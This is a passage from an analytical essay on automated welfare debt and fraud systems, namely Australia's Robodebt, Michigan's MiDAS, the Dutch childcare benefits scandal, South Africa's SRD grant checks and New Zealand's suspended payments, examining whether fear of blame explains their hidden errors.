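The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. DSS supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which approved of averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case, and held back the 2014 warning. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the warning but said that DHS had since changed its process to let people correct the figures. The original plan had already allowed this. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law, and for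 the next two years ministers and officials used that report to answer journalists, academics and a Senate committee.

Some claimants won their cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. DHS disagreed but did not appeal, though an appeal might have settled the question for everyone. It recalculated the debt of each person who won and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so later claimants could not cite them and were less likely to learn of an argument that should have applied to their debts too.

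DHS and DSS also avoided receiving bad news in writing. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and DSS never had it finalised. In 2017 DHS paid the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers the last $469,622 of their contract without taking delivery of their report, which was complete and critical. The anti-corruption investigators found no written record of why.

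### How it came out

Two claimants, Masterton and Amato, took their debts to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers told DHS that there was no legal basis for treating averaged income as Masterton's actual income. DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, as it had done with claimants who won at the tribunal. But at its lawyers' suggestion, it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General concluded in September that averaging could not prove a debt unless other evidence showed steady earnings.

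In November a minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and the court declared in Amato's case that averaged figures could not establish a debt. Other claimants had begun a class action. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it, and the refunds followed.

### Savings or fear of blame

Robodebt partly fits the claim that intolerance of visible failures leads agencies to build systems with hidden errors. Overpaid welfare was a political liability. In a May 2015 press release, Morrison promised to put "a strong welfare cop on the beat". The budget package that included Robodebt also assigned federal police officers to welfare fraud, and ministers often mentioned the two measures together. The Royal Commission heard evidence that fraud was minuscule, and Commissioner Holmes blamed politicians of more than one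 party for giving the opposite impression.

But Morrison's press release looks more like an attempt to win credit than to avoid blame, a distinction Weaver draws. A politician who expects praise for recovering overpayments will pursue them even if nobody has criticised him for making them. The Royal Commission's account of the scheme's origins begins with a government that had promised to control the budget and wanted to recover debts, not with a scandal over overpayments.

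The savings target is a good explanation for the use of automatic income averaging, even if fear of visible failure played no part. The government expected the package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. DHS could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, and the plan required nearly ten times as many. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the forecast savings "could not possibly be achieved" without automatic averaging. Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at DSS, told the Royal Commission that the government rarely started from a policy problem and instead focused on "finding cost savings", as reported in The New Daily's *Morrison ‘looking for problems’ to justify welfare cuts* (2023).

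Measurement was still one-sided, but the agency was rewarded for recovering money rather than punished for wrongful payments. Every recovered dollar counted towards the target, whether or not the claimant had owed it, and the budget did not record false debts. An agency measured this way will neglect wrongful refusals even if nobody would blame it for a wrongful payment.

Ignorance and indifference also played a part. The anti-corruption investigators found that Withnell's division knew little social security law. Its officers had sometimes used averaging before, when a full investigation had found no better evidence. Two of the scheme's developers honestly believed that using it on anyone who didn't reply was no different in principle. Holmes found it remarkable that officials had shown so little interest in whether the scheme was legal. If officials never asked whether averaging was lawful,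 the low visibility of its errors was not their reason for choosing it.

The best evidence that concealment shaped the design is that the Cabinet proposal left out averaging. Legislation to authorise averaging would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had already received benefits, and the Royal Commission thought that parliament and the public would have opposed it. Senior officials generally understood that the Senate might block such a bill. Leaving averaging out avoided that debate, but the risk was that the plan would be rejected, not that anyone would be blamed for overpaying claimants.

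Withnell seems to have acted under pressure from his superior. The investigators concluded that he deceived DSS because her demands had worn him down until he gave up "in favour of a quieter life". Many witnesses described her as controlling and frightening, and Mulgan also describes leaders who did not welcome bad news. In such an office, an official who misses a budget deadline faces immediate consequences, but may face none for years over an unlawful debt. This resembles the one-sided pressure in Leaver's model, except that the critic is the boss and the visible failure is a missing budget measure. However, if "visible failure" includes anything that disappoints a superior, the claim can explain almost anything an official does.

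The two inquiries disagree about how much of this was dishonest. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled the Cabinet committee. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had deliberately misled DSS, but thought colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme was legal before the committee was misled, so he may not have meant to deceive it. The Royal Commission also rejected Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard new testimony that a limited version of the practice had existed, and cleared Morrison. It attributed the scheme's design more to haste and incompetence than to a plan to conceal errors, which further weakens the case for blame avoidance.

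### Why it lasted

Blame avoidance explains the scheme's survival much better than its design. The investigators found that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and they identified fear of blame as her motive. She was responsible for social security law at DSS and had let the scheme proceed against her department's legal advice, so she would very likely be "found at fault" if the Ombudsman declared it invalid. Wilson denied intending to mislead anyone and argued that DHS, which had designed the scheme, would have taken the blame. The investigators inferred their finding from her conduct, on the balance of probabilities, but they also considered her record of opposing unlawful programmes and still thought fear was the most likely explanation.

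Wilson feared blame for false debts, the errors that the claim expects officials to worry about least. By January 2017 those errors had become visible and threatened the people who had let them happen. A heavier penalty for unlawful debts might have made her more careful in 2015, but in 2017 it would have given her a stronger reason to withhold the advice. Any reform that punishes wrongful refusals more severely has to counter this incentive to withhold information, for instance through duties of candour.

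The wish to save money probably helped keep the scheme going at first, and the government twice extended it to further years. That motive explains the later period less well, when DHS had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries and it became clear that the savings would never reach the forecast. Some officials may also have sincerely relied on the Ombudsman's report, but that doesn't easily explain why DSS left the outside lawyers' opinion in draft.

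During the 2015 pilot, staff applied the same averaging rule by hand to people who did not respond, so the error did not depend on software. Automation allowed DHS to send as many letters in a week as it had previously reviewed files in a year, and removed the officer who might have noticed that a student had stopped working in December. This only partly supports the fourth premise, that automation makes errors harder to attribute. Claimants could not tell how their debts had arisen, but the unexplained notices and unpublished tribunal decisions were as much the cause of this as the code. Once investigators had the emails, they could name the people who had chosen the rule.

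### Compensation, findings and reform

The government settled the class action in November 2020 for $112 million. Claimants later reopened the case because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not take into account. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further $548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Most of that appears to be the $1.751 billion in cancelled debts, which the government had no lawful basis for demanding. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that in September the government was preparing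 a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

Few officials have suffered formal consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, and reconsidered only after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet decision, it found that Withnell and Wilson, who had both already retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Morrison and three other officials. It referred no one for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. Centrelink had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes her calling the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing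 but not surprising".

Reform has gone furthest in the procedures that failed in 2015 and 2017. By February 2026 the government reported that it had implemented the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on departments' dealings with the Ombudsman. A proposal to Cabinet should now state whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice about this. Under this rule, the 2014 warning would have been attached to the proposal, making it much harder for Withnell's deception of DSS to reach the committee.

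The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also made recommendations about automated decisions in general. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework under which people could seek review of an automated decision, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. Publishing the rules would have been especially useful in this case, since Whiteford had the expertise to recognise the error in 2017 and lacked only confirmation that DHS was making it. The commission also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit such systems, including for fairness. The government accepted all the commission's institutional recommendations at least in principle, but neither of these was among the ones it reported as complete in February. On 11 March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament,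 was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

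## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Like Robodebt, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spread people's wages evenly over time, but it also treated the resulting discrepancies as fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), falsely accused about 20,000 people between 2013 and 2015. Before MiDAS began, state auditors had criticised the agency for paying out too much, and they did so again after the pandemic. The Michigan case therefore lets us follow one agency's errors as the complaints against it changed.

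### The 2011 audit

In 2011 Michigan's Auditor General, who monitors state agencies for the legislature, estimated that mistakes and fraud at the unemployment agency had cost the state about $260 million. Pluta's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* reported that the agency had overpaid people in thousands of cases without recovering the money, and had missed frauds that should have brought large fines. The agency disputed some of the alleged frauds. Claims had surged during the recession, and the state had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay them.

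Michigan seemed to control improper unemployment payments relatively well by national standards. The Michigan Legislature's *UIA Special Fraud Control Fund* (2011) cites federal estimates that overpayments made up 7.2 per cent of unemployment benefits in Michigan in 2009, against 9.3 per cent nationally, and that fraud made up 0.7 per cent, against about 2 per cent. A low fraud rate can mean that few claimants cheat, or that staff seldom classify false statements as fraud.

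According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, the agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, urged it to change a culture in which employees were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. The consultants also suggested giving claimants fewer ways to answer that an overpayment had been an honest mistake.

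### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS cost $47 million and went live in October 2013. It followed hand-written rules, which the agency called logic trees, and compared each claim with records from employers and government bodies. When it found a discrepancy, such as unreported wages, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits.

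A claimant had 10 days to reply online, or 14 if she dealt with the agency by post. If she missed the deadline, the software recorded that she had deliberately deceived the agency. It did the same if she chose certain answers, even if she also said she had not meant to mislead anyone, because it could not assess her intentions. The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages, and the whole process could run without any employee looking at the case.

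MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account the following May, and she says she never saw it. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund before it had settled the dispute. The agency later admitted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

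The consultants had recommended only partial automation, in which the software would propose a decision, an examiner would review it, and a manager would have to approve any disagreement between the two. They also wanted the questionnaire to state plainly that it concerned fraud and to list the possible penalties. The agency followed neither recommendation. Its previous form had warned claimants that it would treat a failure to respond as fraud, so that practice seems to be older than MiDAS, but the new form omitted the warning.

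### Two error rates

The agency later reviewed about 50,000 fraud findings from this period, involving about 40,000 people. Michigan Public's *State review* reported the result for the fully automated findings, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an interim result for the rest.

| Findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Number reviewed | Wrong or reversed |
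|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | more than 20,000 | about 93% |
| Some staff involvement (about 28,000 in all) | 14,454 by May 2017 | 6,872 (47.5%) |

A reversal does not prove that the claimant was entitled to the money. In 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, a method the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Some of the people cleared this way may have concealed wages. Only 5 per cent of the reversals, about 340 cases, occurred because the agency found no overpayment. The 47.5 per cent reversal rate therefore measures how often the agency could not support its accusation, and the number of honest people among the accused remains unknown.

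The agency also used averaging against Khadija Cole. It calculated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and demanded $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, though the averaged figures alone could not have proved it.

In the table, the error rate for cases with human involvement is about half the rate for those without, but human involvement may not have caused the difference. Cases were not assigned to staff at random, and the ones they handled may have had better evidence to begin with, for example because more of the claimants had replied. The first 14,454 cases reviewed may also differ from those the agency had yet to reach.

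"Some staff involvement" could also mean very little involvement. In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an employee opened the files, and the software then moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still attributed the decisions to an examiner. Employees who made decisions themselves used the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud in either case. The averaging rule also gave the same result whether an employee or the software applied it.

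In about 1,000 cases, the agency reversed its finding after it managed to contact the claimant and obtain new information. This suggests it would have helped to give employees enough time, and the freedom to depart from the rules, to do this before accusing anyone.

### Missing records and ignored warnings

Some false findings came from records that MiDAS could not read. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes problems moving data from a 30-year-old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly told the agency that he had quit his job, but MiDAS accused him of fraud. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and blamed a "glitch". Another claimant faxed his form, which the agency stored in a separate system that MiDAS could not search. The agency never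 confirmed or denied that it had a general problem with converted data.

Administrative judges were therefore pointing out errors more than a year before the agency stopped the automated findings. Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear which director received his advice.

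Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, turned off the automated findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a federal official told her that software may not decide whether someone has committed fraud. She replied that the agency had searched the regulations and found no such limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The Department of Labor formally found a violation in November. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the governor's administration reassigned her in January 2017, and that an audit, at least the fifth critical one since 2011, found the agency still too slow to pursue employers who owed taxes.

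### Who answered for it

Claimants sued the state and its contractors. In a settlement approved in early 2017, the state agreed to stop collecting debts from the automated findings while it reviewed them. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

The contractors tried to pass responsibility back to the agency. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, said it had followed the agency's instructions, and CSG said it had no power to set policy. In 2020, the District Court refused to dismiss the case on these grounds because both companies had helped develop or manage the system. The software's records labeled each step MiDAS had taken "batch" and listed an employee's name beside each step a person had taken. This partly contradicts the fourth premise, that automation makes errors harder to attribute, because the records showed who or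 what had acted on a case. The parties still disputed who was responsible for the rules.

Bauserman and others brought a separate case for damages, which took seven years. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue Michigan for money when it violated their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy existed. The state settled that autumn for $20 million, Bridge Michigan reported.

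### Paying too easily

By then the agency was in trouble for the opposite error, paying people who were not eligible. When the pandemic closed workplaces in March 2020, weekly claims rose to as many as 77 times their usual number. Congress created new benefits for people who did not normally qualify, such as the self-employed, and let them vouch for their own eligibility.

The agency transferred its entire Investigations Division to other work from 28 March to 22 May 2020. Auditors later found that it had also removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay people faster. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) attributes part of the loss to a programming mistake that, for six weeks, allowed MiDAS to pay claims before the screening software had checked them.

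Officials knew they were accepting a risk. In April 2020 the agency's leaders briefed the governor's office on choosing between paying quickly and avoiding overpayments, according to Michigan Public's *Audit* (2021). The agency has also argued, in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), that legislators from both parties were urging it to get money out fast.

In November 2021 the Auditor General estimated that the agency had wrongly paid $3.9 billion to about 347,000 people, roughly a tenth of the $39 billion it had paid out during the pandemic. The agency had used the wrong criteria for one of the new federal benefits. Bridge Michigan reported that the Department of Labor warned the agency about this in June 2020, but that the agency did not correct the criteria until March 2021. A later audit, which covered more kinds of error, put payments to ineligible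 or potentially ineligible people at $10.2 billion.

Steve Gray, the director Governor Gretchen Whitmer had appointed to fix the agency's long-standing problems, resigned over the pandemic payments, as did his interim replacement, Liza Estlund Olson.

Some of the wrongful payments then caused hardship for the people who received them. In the summer of 2021, the agency warned more than 648,000 claimants that they might have to repay benefits because of its own mistake, though it later granted waivers. Audits also found that many people who applied in good faith were unfairly accused of fraud. Reducing the checks on claims had increased both kinds of error, so the change from MiDAS did not simply replace wrongful refusals with wrongful payments.

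### More penalties and a new system

The final pandemic audit, in December 2023, criticised the agency for being too lenient. It found that the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims. It also found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and might have missed the chance to charge another $840 million, as reported in Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*.

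The agency defended itself by saying it had become much stricter. In 2018 it opened 4,506 cases for investigation and imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties, about $8 a case. In 2023, up to its reply to the auditors, it opened 30,938 cases and imposed almost $12.5 million, about $400 a case. It attributed the increase largely to more checks against other government databases and more effort to get answers from employers.

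Michigan has also replaced MiDAS. In November 2022 the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a new system, MiUI, for $78 million. It launched part of MiUI in February 2026 and switched over completely on 9 November 2026. Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026) reports that MiUI handles routine tasks so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. People can no longer file a new claim by phone or use the old automated phone line to confirm that they are still eligible, and they must now confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks. The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026) adds that since July claimants have had to report three work searches a week, up from one. The state has also made benefits more generous, but an eligible person now has more chances to miss a requirement. If someone gives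 up because they cannot use the website, the agency may have no record that it should have paid them.

### Rival explanations

Two years after auditors criticised the agency for overpayments, it introduced software that falsely accused people of fraud. The audit cannot have been the reason the project began, because plans for such software came before it. MichiganVotes' *2009 House Bill 5208* (2009) describes a July 2009 bill to create a fund, financed by penalties, that would buy software to detect overpayments, and CSG was working on the project by about February 2010. The order of events therefore gives weaker support than it first seems to the claim that accountability for visible failures leads to hidden errors, although concern about overpayments may still have motivated the plans, and the audit may have made the rules harsher.

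A simpler explanation for the lack of human review is that the agency wanted to manage with fewer staff. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) says that the agency wanted software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, which would make sense if it had cut its staff or expected to. But saving labour does not explain why the software treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud. It could have recorded them as ordinary overpayments, with no penalty, without needing more staff.

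Bad data conversion explains cases like Kester's, in which the agency had the right information but MiDAS could not find it. It does not explain the averaging of wages or the treatment of unanswered questionnaires, both of which would have produced false findings even if every record had transferred correctly. It also does not explain why the agency let the software keep running for more than a year after judges began to identify the problem.

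Penalty revenue is the strongest rival explanation because it accounts for the harshness of the rules. The Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Revisions* (2012) describes a 2011 law that put penalties and interest from overpaid claimants into a special fund. The agency had to spend the money first on detection software and then on its other work against overpayments, so it stood to gain from a fraud finding even if the finding was false. The state's income from penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, when the legislature took $10 million to help balance the state budget.

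The growth of the fund does not show that officials wrote the rules to raise money. Many of the false findings brought in nothing, since the agency owed refunds in only 13 per cent of the reversed cases with staff involvement. Fear of another bad audit and the wish for revenue both gave the agency a reason to find more fraud, and the two are hard to separate because auditors had complained in 2011 about missed fines.

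The evidence that the MiDAS scandal caused the pandemic overpayments is weaker. Penalties fell very low after the scandal. In 2018 the agency imposed $36,756, less than it had once demanded from Cahoo and Cole together. But it may simply have stopped making false accusations. Showing that it had become too lenient would require evidence that overpayments rose between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic. The pandemic itself is enough to explain most of what followed, since a federal inspector estimated that unemployment agencies across the country had probably paid more than $76 billion to fraudsters.

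Michigan law now makes it harder to punish people who deliberately hide wages, because it requires a week-by-week record of their earnings as proof. If the employer does not supply one, the agency cannot establish fraud, even if the claimant lied. This change in the burden of proof was deliberate, and it protects people like those the agency accused through MiDAS based on average earnings.

Michigan directors lost their jobs over both the false fraud findings and the pandemic overpayments, which counts somewhat against the first premise, that overseers punish visible failures more heavily. However, the state did not reassign Moffet-Massey until more than three years after the false findings began, whereas Gray left about eight months after the pandemic payments began. The overpayments also involved far more money, so the two cases differ in the amount of harm as well as its visibility. The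 director appointed in October 2021 was the agency's eleventh in eleven years. With that turnover, most directors could expect to leave before anyone added up the errors made under them.

The claim can be tested again under MiUI. Auditors have recently been pressing for higher penalties, as they did before MiDAS, but the law now requires better evidence of fraud. If the pressure matters more than the safeguard, wrongful fraud findings should rise. The agency could check this by having independent examiners contact a random sample of the people it accuses, including those who never replied.

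## Wrongful refusals in the Netherlands, South Africa and New Zealand

In the Netherlands, a public scandal over benefit fraud came before the harshest period of enforcement, whereas Michigan planned its fraud software before an audit criticised overpayments. In April 2013 a Dutch television programme showed how organised groups brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed rent and healthcare benefits in their names. The junior finance minister survived a vote of no confidence, and the tax office, which pays these benefits, formed a team to hunt for organised fraud. Over the next few years the tax office ruined many families because of small mistakes in their claims for a different benefit, childcare.

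But the harm began before 2013. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefit. The rule that made these demands so large was older than the Bulgarian fraud.

### How a small fault cost a whole year's benefit

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, based on their expected income and hours of care. Afterwards they must be able to show what the care cost and that they paid their own share. For years the tax office cancelled the whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove the full payment. DutchNews (2023) reports that the office also treated late paperwork as a sign of fraud.

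Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the mother owing €2,000. She can prove that she paid €1,800 of her share, but not the other €200. She has accounted for 98.3 per cent of the cost, so a proportional rule would let her keep €9,833 and reclaim €167. The tax office would have reclaimed the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this rule until October 2019, when it ruled that parents could keep the benefit for costs they had demonstrably paid. The official would have been right that €200 was unaccounted for, but by the 2019 standard €9,833 of the demand was a wrongful refusal.

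DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes how the tax office demanded €1,500 a month from a mother, Gerda, which was more than she earned. Late-payment penalties raised the family's debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took her two young daughters into care. Counts of the children removed from affected families range from about 1,600 to 3,104. Neither figure measures how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

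### The risk model and nationality

From 2013 the tax office used a risk classification model to choose which childcare claims to check. The model learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International, which studied the model in 2021, reported that these reviewers were not told why a claim had scored highly. They therefore had to look for a fault without that information, and under the all-or-nothing rule almost any fault was enough to refuse the whole claim.

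One of the model's indicators was whether the claimant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to officials using nationality to look for organised fraud. The Independent mentions an earlier finding that the tax office had singled people out for holding two nationalities, and the office admitted giving about 11,000 people extra scrutiny. The model learned from earlier checks, so it could repeat any such bias.

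The model was only part of the problem, because it selected claims but officials decided them, and the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the demand. The anti-fraud team also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because they used a childminding agency the team suspected, and doing this required no model. The Dutch affair is therefore weaker evidence about automation than Robodebt or MiDAS, where software could produce a debt or an accusation by itself.

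### What the inquiries say about the fraud scandal

Parliament investigated twice. The first inquiry reported in December 2020 and found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned a month later. The first inquiry established what happened but not how it could have happened, so a second one examined the government's whole approach to fraud, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

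The second inquiry reported in February 2024 and blamed a political and social climate that had hardened over many years. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the committee thought this climate allowed the hunt for fraud to continue for years largely unnoticed. The inquiry's report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, concludes first that bad choices in designing, introducing and amending laws laid the basis for much of the misery, and second that the government treated people who had made a small mistake as fraudsters.

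These conclusions only partly support the claim about visible failures. The Bulgarian fraud was a visible case of wrongful payment, politicians demanded action, and the tax office became stricter with people who had nothing to do with the fraud. That fits the first two premises, that overseers punish visible failures more heavily and that agencies respond. But the scandal can't explain a rule that was already in force, and the committee's emphasis on legislation suggests that parents would have suffered even without the scandal. The tax office also had a financial motive. Amnesty reported that it had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the extra enforcement, so it benefited from every large demand, whether or not the demand was justified.

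There is little sign that officials chose the model because its errors would be hard to notice. As in Robodebt, the evidence of concealment is stronger for the later years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

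### Compensation and the opposite error

Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. The government has finished nearly all the main assessments of who was a victim and is working through claims for additional damages, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), a progress report on the first half of the year. One foundation handling these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to reach at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reported in September that Palmen has set up a task force to speed up the process.

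The children's claims are less advanced. Gerda's daughters, now 12 and 13, have recently come home, but the government has for now dropped a promised re-examination of all the removals, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked Palmen about the ruling.

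The compensation scheme has meanwhile made large errors in the other direction. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, a total of at least €600 million. NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored several internal warnings and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

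After 2020 the worst thing an official could do was turn away a genuine victim, and the ministry began to make wrongful payments on a large scale. This is unusually good evidence that agencies respond to one-sided pressure, because a wish to save money can't explain it. But fear of blame is not the only possible explanation. Parliament wanted fast payment, and a government that has ruined people may reasonably decide that paying some who don't qualify is better than making victims prove their case again. That would justify a generous rule at the start, but it is a poor reason to ignore later warnings that the rule was delaying payments to victims.

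### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's government also refused many people it was supposed to help, but it has openly defended this as all it can afford. It introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. The grant is now R370 (about US$23) a month, little more than half the food poverty line, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people.

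Regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the software's decision final. The software first looks for an applicant in government databases, such as lists of people who receive another benefit, and then checks how much money has come into their bank account. Suppose the limit is R624 a month, and a woman who earns nothing receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The software counts the R700 as her income and refuses her. A caseworker could have asked what the money was for. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that checks without human review misread informal livelihoods in this way.

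The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rands. The checks probably did not cause the whole drop, because the government also changed the income limit that year and some people could not apply online.

In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. The High Court in Pretoria ruled in January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the applicants told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and that the agency rejected 99 per cent of appeals. These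 are one side's figures, but if about a third of refusals are wrong, and the people who appeal are typical of those refused, a working appeals process should overturn about 33 refusals in every 100 appeals rather than one.

Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported that the judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people who have no phone. The Treasury replied that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people in the target group would cost about R81 billion, so the Treasury must be assuming a larger grant or more recipients. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November and that the government says it can't settle its policy on basic income support until the court rules.

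A limited budget is enough to explain the South African checks, because a wrongful payment costs the Treasury money and a wrongful refusal saves it, whether or not anyone would be blamed for either. Anyone could also see the scale of the exclusion by comparing the 5.6 million recipients with the target of 18.3 million, but outsiders could not easily tell which refusals were wrong.

### New Zealand's suspended payments

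New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended thousands of payments in 2026. By 10 September, it had apologised, repaid the money and published a review. The suspensions began with a 2025 law, passed under urgency, that requires about 330,000 people a year to confirm their circumstances or lose their payments. The ministry wanted the checks partly because the government had decided to count rent from boarders when calculating housing support. The ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) estimated that the checks could save NZ$238 million over five years, and concluded that the ministry lacked the staff to do them by hand.

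The law caused the first error. If someone did not complete the check in time, the ministry had to suspend every payment not on a list of exemptions. The list in the New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* included ordinary pensions but not the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating. The ministry had meant to protect that payment for pensioners but forgot to include it. As a result, 16,270 pensioners kept their pensions but lost their heating money, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026).

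The second error affected people who had replied on time. The ministry expected a third of them to report a change in their circumstances, which staff would have to deal with, but about 80 per cent reported one. Fewer people than expected used the online form, and a fault stopped some email alerts. Staff fell behind, and the ministry suspended payments to people whose replies it had not yet processed. As a result, it owed an average of NZ$390 to 2,460 people on a main benefit and NZ$140 to 11,990 people who received supplementary help. Some people were in both groups, and some had their payments restored before they missed any money.

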